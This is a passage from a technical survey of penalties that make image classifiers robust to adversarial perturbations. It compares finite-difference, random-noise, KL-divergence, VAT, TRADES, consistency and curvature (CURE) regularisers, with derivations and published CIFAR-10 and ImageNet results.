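and the curvature term can be negative. A loss that rises steeply and then bends back down within the step gets a smaller penalty than its slope deserves.

A larger step can make the penalty less effective. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to networks that rate the quality of a photograph from 0 to 100. Without the penalty, FGSM changed one network's ratings by 32.8 points (root mean square). With the penalty, the change was 7.4 points for $h = 0.001$, 19.1 for 0.01, 28.8 for 0.1 and 18.8 for 1. The smallest step also caused the largest drop in rank correlation with human ratings on unaltered photographs, from 0.866 to 0.788. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results at large $h$ to a poor approximation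 of the gradient. The fixed penalty weight probably contributed too, because the penalty is divided by $h^2$ and so becomes weaker at large $h$ if the rating levels off with distance.

### How robust the finite-difference models were

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images per model with PGD and three attacks that can get around masked gradients, and kept the most successful attack on each image. In the ImageNet figures, a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five.

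| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, finite-difference penalty | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 7-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 93.06% | 9.79% | 1.06% | 20.3 |
| ImageNet, finite-difference penalty | 89.74% | 47.21% | 4.07% | 33.9 |

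On CIFAR-10, the penalty took less than half as long as PGD training and kept more clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was nearly 13 points lower. The evaluation used attacks that predate AutoAttack, which would probably lower all the robust accuracies somewhat.

On ImageNet the penalised model resisted about half the attacks at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. It did better against ℓ2 attacks, which its penalty targeted, with the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rising from 0.55 to 1.75. Finlay and Oberman had no time to train an ImageNet model with multi-step PGD, so they compared theirs only with an undefended model. Their ResNet-50 also used ReLU, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that gradient penalties work much better with smooth activations. The 2019 result is good evidence that the finite difference scales to ImageNet, but much weaker evidence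 about how robust an ImageNet model can become.

In practice, the penalty made the loss closer to linear well beyond the neighbouring point, although the formula doesn't guarantee this. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient norm fell from 3.05 for the ordinary model to 0.35 for a model with a strong ℓ2 penalty. The estimated linearisation error at an ℓ2 distance of 1, a hundred times the training step, fell from 3.13 to 0.05, compared with 0.06 for the PGD-trained model.

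The robustness bound is less reliable in practice than in theory because nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples. For one CIFAR-10 model with a weak penalty, the estimated upper bound on the error rate was 19.40% for perturbations of size 2/255, but attacks raised the error rate to 24.92%.

### A random neighbour

The neighbour need not lie along the gradient. Suppose training picks it at random, changing each input value independently by a uniform amount between −ε and ε, and compares the logits at the two points. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each input value. For small changes $f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta$. The uniform distribution has mean zero and variance $\epsilon^2/3$, and different coordinates are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = (\epsilon^2/3)I$ and

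$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(J\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]J^\top\big) = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$, so a random neighbour gives a penalty on the slope of every logit at once, without a backward pass to the image. One draw gives a noisy estimate of the average, but training draws a new neighbour at every update.

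The next terms show what a finite radius adds. Write $q_k(\delta) = \delta^\top H_k \delta$ for the curvature term of logit $k$, where $H_k$ is its matrix of second derivatives, and $t_k(\delta)$ for the corresponding third-derivative term. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2 = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\|J\|_F^2 + \frac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|q(\delta)\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(J\delta)^\top t(\delta)\big] + O(\epsilon^6).$$

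The product of slope and curvature averages to zero, because it changes sign when δ does and a random neighbour is as likely to be at −δ as at δ. Negative curvature therefore can't cancel slope, as it could with a step along the gradient. Both remaining corrections grow as ε⁴. The curvature correction is never negative, so the penalty discourages curvature even though training never computes a second derivative. The third-derivative correction can have either sign.

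For the two-pixel image with change in loss $\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 3\delta_1\delta_2$ and ε = 1, the slope contributes 1/3 to the penalty for each pixel, or 2/3 in total. The curvature contributes $9 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = 1$, which is 60% of the total penalty of 5/3.

Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, studied such terms with the plateau problem in mind. They proposed penalising the Jacobian at a randomly shifted copy of the input, which again adds a term for the squared size of the Hessian. On MNIST the test error was 1.82% for a plain network, 1.31% with the Jacobian penalty and 1.19% with the penalty on noisy copies. The experiments measured ordinary generalisation, without attacks, and the method still has to differentiate a Jacobian. Their fourth-order formula for noise training keeps only the terms in which all four factors come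 from the same input value, so it would give zero for the two-pixel image, where all the curvature is in the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian.

### Training with noise

Adding random noise to training images is an older way to smooth a model, and the mathematics is almost the same. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it amounts to a penalty on the Jacobian. (Tikhonov regularisation is a general name for penalties on the squared size of a function or its derivatives.) For a single output $f$, a target $y$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, the average squared error is

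$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\Big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 + (f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\Big].$$

For uniform noise, $\sigma^2 = \epsilon^2/3$, which gives the same slope penalty as the random neighbour. The last term contains second derivatives and can be negative, but Bishop argued that we can ignore it during training. At the minimum, a flexible enough network outputs the average target for each input, up to an error of order $\sigma^2$, so the last term averages to zero to leading order.

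The argument concerns the end of training, and several works question how broadly it holds. Rifai and colleagues warn that the term can reward very high curvature if the model overshoots or undershoots on average. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) states that the term vanishes when the model fits its training data. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) examines the same step for noise added to the weights and reports that the part assumed to be negligible has a significant and harmful effect on training.

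An output-distance penalty compares $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(x)$, not with the label, so the disputed term in $f(x) - y$ does not appear. This is an advantage in adversarial training, where models often fit their training data poorly.

Finlay and Oberman roughly tested the equivalence using randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the votes to certify that no ℓ2 perturbation up to some size changes the answer. They reasoned that a gradient penalty should prepare a model for smoothing about as well as training on noise does. On CIFAR-10, their penalised model had a certified accuracy of 53% at radius 0.25, compared with 60% for a published model trained on noise. At radius 1 the figures were 10% and 23%. The gap widens with radius, as one would expect if the equivalence holds only for small noise.

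### Comparing probabilities

Many methods compare the probabilities after softmax instead of the logits. They mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/p'_i)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities $p$ and $p'$ are equal and grows as they move apart. If the logits change by $u$ between the image and its neighbour, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \sum_i p_i e^{u_i} - \sum_i p_i u_i.$$

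Expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order cancels the linear terms and leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J\delta)^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)(J\delta).$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. Adding the same number to every logit gives zero variance and is not penalised, whereas a squared logit distance would penalise this shift even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

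*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result in terms of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes as its input moves. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2026) shows that a family of divergences has the same second-order form up to a constant. The constant is 1/2 for KL and 1/8 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Replacing KL with Jensen–Shannon therefore has about the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by four, as long as the outputs change only slightly.

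The probability weights matter far more. With two classes, let $a$ be the difference between the two logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. The expansion becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\nabla a^\top \delta)^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so the penalty on the same slope is about 250 times smaller where the model is confident. Bishop's formula for noise training with cross-entropy contains the same factor when written in terms of the slope of the logits, so noise training also penalizes slope only weakly on confident images.

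But the expansion holds only for small changes. Suppose a model has $p = 0.999$, so $a \approx 6.9$. Lowering $a$ by 1 gives an exact divergence of about 0.0007, compared with 0.12 for the same change from $p = 0.5$. Lowering $a$ to −1, which flips the decision, gives an exact divergence of 1.30, about 40 times what the quadratic formula predicts. At confident images, KL hardly responds to slopes but responds strongly to a neighbour that flips the model's decision. It therefore depends heavily on the neighbour being close to the worst case.

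*On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) tested what the quadratic formula loses by comparing two penalties. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, penalises the KL divergence between the model's outputs on an image and on an attacked copy. The other penalty uses the formula at the image alone. On CIFAR-10, models trained with this derivative penalty were more robust than undefended models but less robust than models trained on perturbed images, and their clean accuracy was lower than that of either. The result fits the arithmetic above, but the experiment was small, with 15 epochs and one penalty weight, and its network used ReLU, which hampers penalties on exact derivatives.

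In the same experiment, TRADES with the KL term weighted at 10,000 produced a model that labelled every image a ship. This model has perfect local constancy but is useless as a classifier, so a small loss gap alone does not show that a model is accurate.

### Comparing gradients

The third option is to compare the input gradients at the two points. The difference between them is the Hessian, averaged along the segment from one to the other, times the displacement:

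$$\nabla L(x+\delta) - \nabla L(x) = \Big[\int_0^1 H(x+s\delta)\,ds\Big]\delta \approx H\delta.$$

Karakida and colleagues use the same identity for weights. For a random neighbour, the expected squared distance between gradients is about $(\epsilon^2/3)\|H\|_F^2$, by the same calculation as for the Jacobian. Curvature thus enters a gradient-distance penalty at order ε², but an output-distance penalty only at order ε⁴.

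The function $cx^2/2$ at $x = 0$ isolates this difference, because its slope there is zero. The output changes by $c\delta^2/2$ and the gradient by $c\delta$. Since $\mathbb{E}\,\delta^2 = \epsilon^2/3$ and $\mathbb{E}\,\delta^4 = \epsilon^4/5$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{c\delta^2}{2}\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{c^2\epsilon^4}{20}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(c\delta)^2\big] = \frac{c^2\epsilon^2}{3}.$$

At ε = 8/255 the gradient version is about 6,800 times larger. Most of that difference comes from units, and a larger penalty weight would make up for it. But changing the weight doesn't change the proportion of slope to curvature in the penalty. If the function also has slope $a$, the output-distance penalty becomes $a^2\epsilon^2/3 + c^2\epsilon^4/20$. With $a = 1$, the curvature term is 1.5% of the penalty when $c = 10$ and about 60% when $c = 100$. An output-distance penalty therefore acts mainly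 on slope until the curvature is strong enough to change the gradient substantially within the ball.

The gradient-distance penalty has the opposite weakness, since it is zero for a steep straight line, whose gradient is the same everywhere. The penalty also contains input gradients, so training on it needs double backpropagation. Li and Spratling say that other methods compare the results of forward passes to avoid this extra computation.

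Applying each penalty to the steep line, the sine wave and the plateau, with random neighbours at 8/255, gives these averages:

| Margin at distance δ | Slope at the image only, $\epsilon^2 f'^2/3$ | Squared output difference | Squared gradient difference | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + 50\delta$ | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | No |
| $1 + 0.01\sin(1000\delta)$ | 0.033 | 0.00005 | 150 | Yes |
| 1, dropping to −1 beyond δ = 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 away from the step | No |

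Only the squared output difference gives both vulnerable functions a larger penalty than the robust one. It is close to zero for the sine wave, whose steep slopes never add up to a large change in output. Finlay and Oberman's method gives the plateau no penalty because the gradient there is zero, so the neighbouring point it compares with the image is the image itself. The gradient difference penalises only the robust function.

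The plateau's 0.09 comes entirely from the roughly one in 46 draws that land beyond the step. For the rest, the two outputs are identical, so the penalty is zero.

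## Choosing the neighbour: random draw, search, or the training attack

On the plateau, a random neighbour sometimes lands beyond the step, while a gradient-guided search has no slope to follow. A random draw is therefore a reasonable choice in one dimension. But images have thousands of dimensions, where a random draw almost never comes near the point an attacker would choose.

Published methods get the neighbour by adding random noise, applying data augmentation (such as flips and crops), searching for the point where the output changes most, or reusing the adversarial example that training has already built.

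### Random noise

Stability training takes the simplest route. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted models to treat near-identical pictures alike. One classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although the two frames looked the same. JPEG compression, resizing and cropping caused similar jumps. Their objective is

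$$L(x, y; \theta) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big), \qquad x' = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

so each pixel value gets its own draw of Gaussian noise. For classification, $D$ is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the clean output.

The label loss applies only to the clean image. Zheng and colleagues found that training on the noisy copies as if they were ordinary data made the model underfit. On an image-ranking task, the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2.

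Each update needs a forward and a backward pass at two points instead of one. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by training normally first, then fine-tuning only the last layers with the penalty. They report that this worked as well as using the penalty from the start. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) found in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* that, on ImageNet, stability training matched or beat data augmentation on specific distortions and generalised better to distortions not used in training.

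### What a random neighbour misses

Take a model with two inputs and the linear output $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, and let ε = 0.1. If each input moves by a uniform random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the expected squared change in output is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,(3^2 + 4^2) = \frac{0.01}{3}\times 25 \approx 0.083.$$

The worst neighbour moves both inputs by the full budget in the same direction. The output changes by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the squared change is 0.49, almost six times the average for a random draw.

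For a linear output with any weights $w$, the ratio of the worst squared change to the average one is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\|w\|_1^2}{(\epsilon^2/3)\|w\|_2^2} = 3\,\frac{\|w\|_1^2}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

The ratio is 3 when a single input has all the weight, and $3n$ when $n$ inputs have weights of equal size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the ratio can reach 9,216. Equal weights are an extreme case, but normally distributed weights would still give a ratio of about 5,900.

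Random input changes mostly cancel each other, while an attacker chooses changes that add up. With 3,072 equal weights, the worst change in the output is 96 times the root-mean-square change from a random draw. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a sum of independent random terms is to stray far from its average. It puts the chance that a random draw achieves even half of the worst change below $10^{-166}$, so no realistic amount of training would produce such a draw.

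A larger penalty weight makes up for only part of this. The weight vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) get the same random penalty, 0.083, because both have an ℓ2 norm of 5, but their worst squared changes are 0.25 and 0.49. A random neighbour therefore doesn't discourage the model from spreading its sensitivity over many pixels, which is what an ℓ∞ attacker exploits.

With several outputs, the Jacobian $J$ takes the place of the weights. To first order, the worst neighbour then measures

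$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|J\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\,\|J\|_{\infty \to 2}.$$

The norm on the right is an operator norm, the size of the largest output the matrix can produce from an input of size 1. It is 7 for the linear example, whereas sampling random neighbours measures the Frobenius norm, which is 5. The maximum lies at a corner of the epsilon-ball, which has $2^{3072}$ corners for a CIFAR-10 image, so training has to search for a good one.

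Experiments support the arithmetic. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model with stability training. It had 94.64% clean accuracy, but only 0.15% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 0.031 (about 8/255). Zheng and colleagues wanted stability under everyday distortions, so this isn't a fair test of their aim, but it rules out the method as a defence against attacks.

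Random noise can still give robustness if it is much larger than the attack and prepares the model for randomised smoothing. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained with a KL penalty and noise of σ = 0.25, which has an ℓ2 length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. With labelled data alone, the smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 58.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 0.435.

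Some researchers care more about typical perturbations than about the worst one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model withstands a randomly drawn perturbation. The method still generates adversarial examples, but gives less weight to those with the highest loss. A random neighbour suits that goal much better than it suits worst-case robustness.

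### Virtual adversarial training

A search looks for the neighbour that changes the output most. It can't start at $x$ itself. The distance between the two outputs is zero there, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. In the linear example, the squared distance is $(3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2)^2$ and its gradient is

$$2\,(3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2)\,(3, 4),$$

which vanishes at δ = (0, 0). An attack on the label loss has no such problem, because the label loss usually has a slope at $x$.

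Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, get around the problem by starting a tiny distance away. Their method, VAT, works under an ℓ2 budget:

1. Run the model on $x$ and keep the output probabilities as a constant.
2. Draw a random direction $d$ of length one, and run the model at $x + \xi d$ with $\xi = 10^{-6}$.
3. Backpropagate the KL divergence between the two outputs to the input, and scale the resulting gradient to length ε. This is the perturbation $r$.
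4. Run the model at $x + r$, and add the KL divergence between its output and the stored one to the training loss.

The training update treats $r$ as a constant. Steps 2 and 3 are one round of power iteration, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. Near $x$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives at $x$. The divergence's gradient at $\xi d$ is therefore about $\xi H d$, and repeated multiplication by $H$ turns almost any $d$ towards the most sensitive direction.

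In the linear example one round is enough, because the gradient points along (3, 4) or directly away from it unless the starting direction is exactly perpendicular to (3, 4). With ε = 0.1 the neighbour is at (0.06, 0.08), and the squared change in output is 0.25, twice the average over random directions of the same length. Miyato and colleagues were surprised that one round was also enough on real networks. Part of the explanation may be that with ten classes $H$ has rank at most nine, so a single multiplication by $H$ removes all but nine of the 3,072 dimensions.

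Each update takes one backpropagation for the label loss, one for the search and one for the penalty. Miyato and colleagues compared this search with a random draw from the ℓ2 sphere, using the same penalty. The figures below are error rates on unmodified test images.

| Task | No penalty | Random neighbour | Searched neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
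| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

In the first comparison, each method had its own tuned settings, so a penalty that was too small can't alone explain why the random neighbour did worse. Miyato and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the search finds nearly the same direction each time, which makes the weight updates less noisy. Second, it penalises the largest eigenvalue of $H$, whereas a random neighbour penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues. Their results provide little evidence about strong attacks, since VAT uses only one search step.

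The same search works on text. Words can't change by a small amount, but a language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, which can. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to the embeddings, takes one gradient step that increases the KL divergence (summed over both directions), and pulls the result back to within $10^{-5}$ of the original. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning the language model BERT with SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. SMART also limits how far each update can move the model, so the gain can't be attributed to the neighbour alone.

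### TRADES

TRADES applies the search to ℓ∞ attacks and takes many steps. Zhang and colleagues minimise

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where the second term compares the two outputs. In the usual implementation it is a KL divergence. Each update goes as follows:

1. Set $x' = x + 0.001\,\eta$, where η is standard Gaussian noise.
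2. Run the model at $x'$ and backpropagate the divergence between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ to the input.
3. Move every value of $x'$ by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pull back any value that is more than 0.031 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten moves are complete.
5. Update the weights on the label loss at $x$ plus $1/\lambda$ times the divergence at the final $x'$.

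In the linear example, a start at (0.001, −0.0005) makes $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$ slightly positive, so both gradient components are positive and the search moves to the corner (0.1, 0.1), where the squared distance is 0.49. From the opposite start, (−0.001, 0.0005), it reaches (−0.1, −0.1), which gives the same distance. The gradient near $x$ is tiny, but the sign step does not depend on its size.

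Like stability training, TRADES applies the label loss only to the clean image. The penalty alone must provide the robustness, so its weight matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues write this weight as $1/\lambda$, so a smaller λ gives a stronger penalty. They illustrate the two extremes with inputs between 0 and 1 whose class alternates in stripes of width ε. A very weak penalty leads to a classifier that follows the stripes. It makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can flip every one of its answers. A very strong penalty leads to a classifier that always gives the same answer and is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

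On CIFAR-10, with a small residual network and 20-step PGD, the trade-off looked like this:

| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 6$, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

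Carmon and colleagues point out that the published formula and the code put the outputs into the KL divergence in opposite orders. The order hardly matters when the outputs are close, but for the confident image in the previous section, whose probability falls from 0.999 to 0.27, the code's order gives 1.30 and the formula's gives about 4.5. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines how training can also become unstable and make a model look more robust than it is.

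### Reusing the training attack

Ordinary adversarial training already produces a neighbour of $x$, the example built to raise the label loss. A penalty can compare the outputs at this example and at $x$, and the only extra computation is one forward and one backward pass at $x$. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the two sets of logits, and Li and Spratling's penalty also weights the logit differences.

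If the linear output is the margin of the correct class, the label attack moves to (−0.1, −0.1) and the squared change is 0.49, so reuse finds the worst neighbour without extra search. On a curved loss, reuse may miss the worst neighbour, and a weak attack then gives a weak penalty. In the earlier two-pixel example, FGSM picks the corner (1, 1), where the squared change in loss is 1, but the squared change is 9 at the corner that raises the loss most.

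The search for the largest output distance also has a weakness on images that the model misclassifies. Suppose the linear output, the log-odds of the correct class, is −2, so the model gives that class a probability of 12%. The label attack lowers the log-odds to −2.7, which gives a KL divergence of 0.022, while raising them to −1.3 gives 0.031. A search for the largest divergence therefore picks the corner where the model is closer to the right answer, and the penalty then discourages the model from improving there. On correctly classified images, the two searches agree in this example.

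### Two augmented copies

Data augmentation supplies neighbours outside the epsilon-ball. In the linear example, a horizontal flip swaps the two inputs, turning (0.2, 0.7) into (0.7, 0.2). Each input moves by 0.5, five times the budget, and the output changes from 3.4 to 2.9, for a squared change of 0.25. The penalty no longer measures slope. The weights (30, 30) give the same output before and after the flip, so they get no penalty, although an attacker within the budget can change their output by 6.

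Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, found that such a penalty makes models less robust to attack. They augmented each CIFAR-10 image twice, with random crops, flips, blanked-out squares and other changes, and compared the model's outputs on the two versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. All the models they compared were also adversarially trained.

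| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Between the two clean copies | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| Between the two copies after attacking each | 86.45% | 56.38% |

The method in the last row, Consistency, runs a separate ten-step attack on each copy before comparing them. Attacking only one copy gave 53.20%, no better than attacking neither. Tack and colleagues attribute the benefit to the wrong class that an attack produces, which is most often the class that the model already most easily confuses with the correct one. That class gives information about the image beyond its label, and it should stay the same when the image is cropped or flipped.

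The consistency penalty doesn't limit slope directly. In the linear example, attacking both copies lowers both outputs by 0.7 and leaves the difference between them at 0.5. The adversarial training loss still has to limit the slope, while the penalty mainly helps the resulting robustness carry over to test images.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to points between the two copies. The method blends the two attacked copies into one image and trains the model's output on that image to match its outputs on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. The output can then change gradually from one copy to the other and doesn't have to be equal at both.

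### Counting the passes

If one forward and one backward pass at one input count as a single pass, each kind of neighbour adds to the $K+1$ passes of adversarial training with a $K$-step attack as follows:

| Neighbour | Passes per update | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $K+1$ | 2 | 11 |
| The training attack, reused | $K+2$ | 3 | 12 |
| Search that replaces the training attack (TRADES) | $K+2$ | 3 | 12 |
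| Random noise | $K+3$ | 4 | 13 |
| Two attacked copies (Consistency) | $2K+2$ | 4 | 22 |
| Separate search of $K$ steps | $2K+3$ | 5 | 23 |

Random noise saves computation only when there is no attack to reuse. Stability training by itself takes two passes. If training already includes an attack, random noise takes more passes than reusing that attack, because the model has to run at both $x$ and the random point.

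Consistency doubles the computation of PGD training, but Tack and colleagues report that halving the training steps to compensate left robust accuracy almost unchanged. LogitAlign, which Li and Spratling describe, also attacks two starting points, the image and a random neighbour, so it takes as many passes as Consistency.

### Training without labels

An output distance compares the model's outputs at an input and its neighbour, so neither the penalty nor the search for the neighbour needs a label. This is useful because robustness needs a lot of data, and unlabelled images are far cheaper to collect than labelled ones. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes of answer within the epsilon-ball. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which has 87% clean and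 46% robust accuracy, changes of answer account for much more of the error than ordinary mistakes, and they can be estimated without labels.

Uesato and colleagues proposed unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). One version minimises the KL divergence between the output at an unlabelled image and the output at the worst neighbour PGD finds. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to predict pseudo-labels for the rest, and then runs adversarial training on those pseudo-labels. UAT++ combines the two.

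With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best existing method reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. UAT++ reached 54.1% by adding 32,000 unlabelled images, compared with 55.5% when those images had their true labels. Even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the second version beat training on the labelled images alone by 6.3 points. This fits the idea that unlabelled images mainly teach the model to keep its predictions stable.

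Carmon and colleagues independently developed robust self-training (RST), which also starts with pseudo-labels, then trains with the TRADES loss on labelled and pseudo-labelled images together. They added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the uncurated web collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5% under the strongest of several attacks, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On house numbers, with a budget of 4/255, an extra 531,000 images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with them.

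Uesato and colleagues had less success with the same web collection. Under their strongest attack, 200,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 52.58% for TRADES to 53.35% on a network of the same size. They highlight a result of 56.30%, but that came from a network about three times as deep. With 500,000 images, accuracy fell to 48.99%, which they attribute to images that belong to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues may have avoided this fall because they selected their 500,000 images with a classifier that had an extra "none of these" class.

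The label-free distance doesn't explain all of these gains. Carmon and colleagues also adapted VAT to robust training, using unlabelled images only in the output distance, and found little benefit over labelled data alone. RST was 3 to 6 points more accurate. Pseudo-labels also did better than the distance alone in Uesato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments when there were many unlabelled images. A model can reduce the distance by making the same uncertain prediction for every image, which pseudo-labels penalise.

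## Choosing what to compare: logits, losses or input gradients

Stability training, virtual adversarial training and TRADES choose the nearby input differently, but all of them compare the model's output probabilities there with those at the original input. Other methods compare input gradients or measure how far the loss is from linear. The last two penalties often make models robust, even though both are zero for a steep linear loss, which an attacker can exploit. They do so partly because most of these methods also train on attacked images, and partly because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss.

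### CURE: the difference between two gradients

To see how adversarial training affects curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and compared the eigenvalues of $H$, which measure curvature along different directions, before and after. The largest eigenvalues became much smaller. Simple attacks also became almost as effective as complex ones. At a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network's was 61.0% and 56.9%.

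Low curvature could be the cause of this robustness or a side effect of it. To find out, they trained for low curvature directly, without adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularization), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals an average over random directions $z$ and needs only gradients:

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\|Hz\|_2^2, \qquad Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

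Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues are large, so most random directions would miss them. The input gradient is a much better guide. Its cosine with the direction of highest curvature was 0.43 on the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE therefore takes one step of length $h$ along the sign of the gradient and minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|_2}.$$

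Each update takes about four passes, two to compute the gradients and two to differentiate them with respect to the weights. Ten-step PGD training takes eleven passes per update.

The paper leaves some doubt about how far away the neighbour is. It gives $h = 1.5$ and pixel values from 0 to 255, and on that scale the step moves each value by only 0.03. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same $h$ would move each value by 6.9/255, nearly the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe CURE's neighbour as the FGSM point, which fits the larger step.

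Twenty epochs of fine-tuning gave these results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
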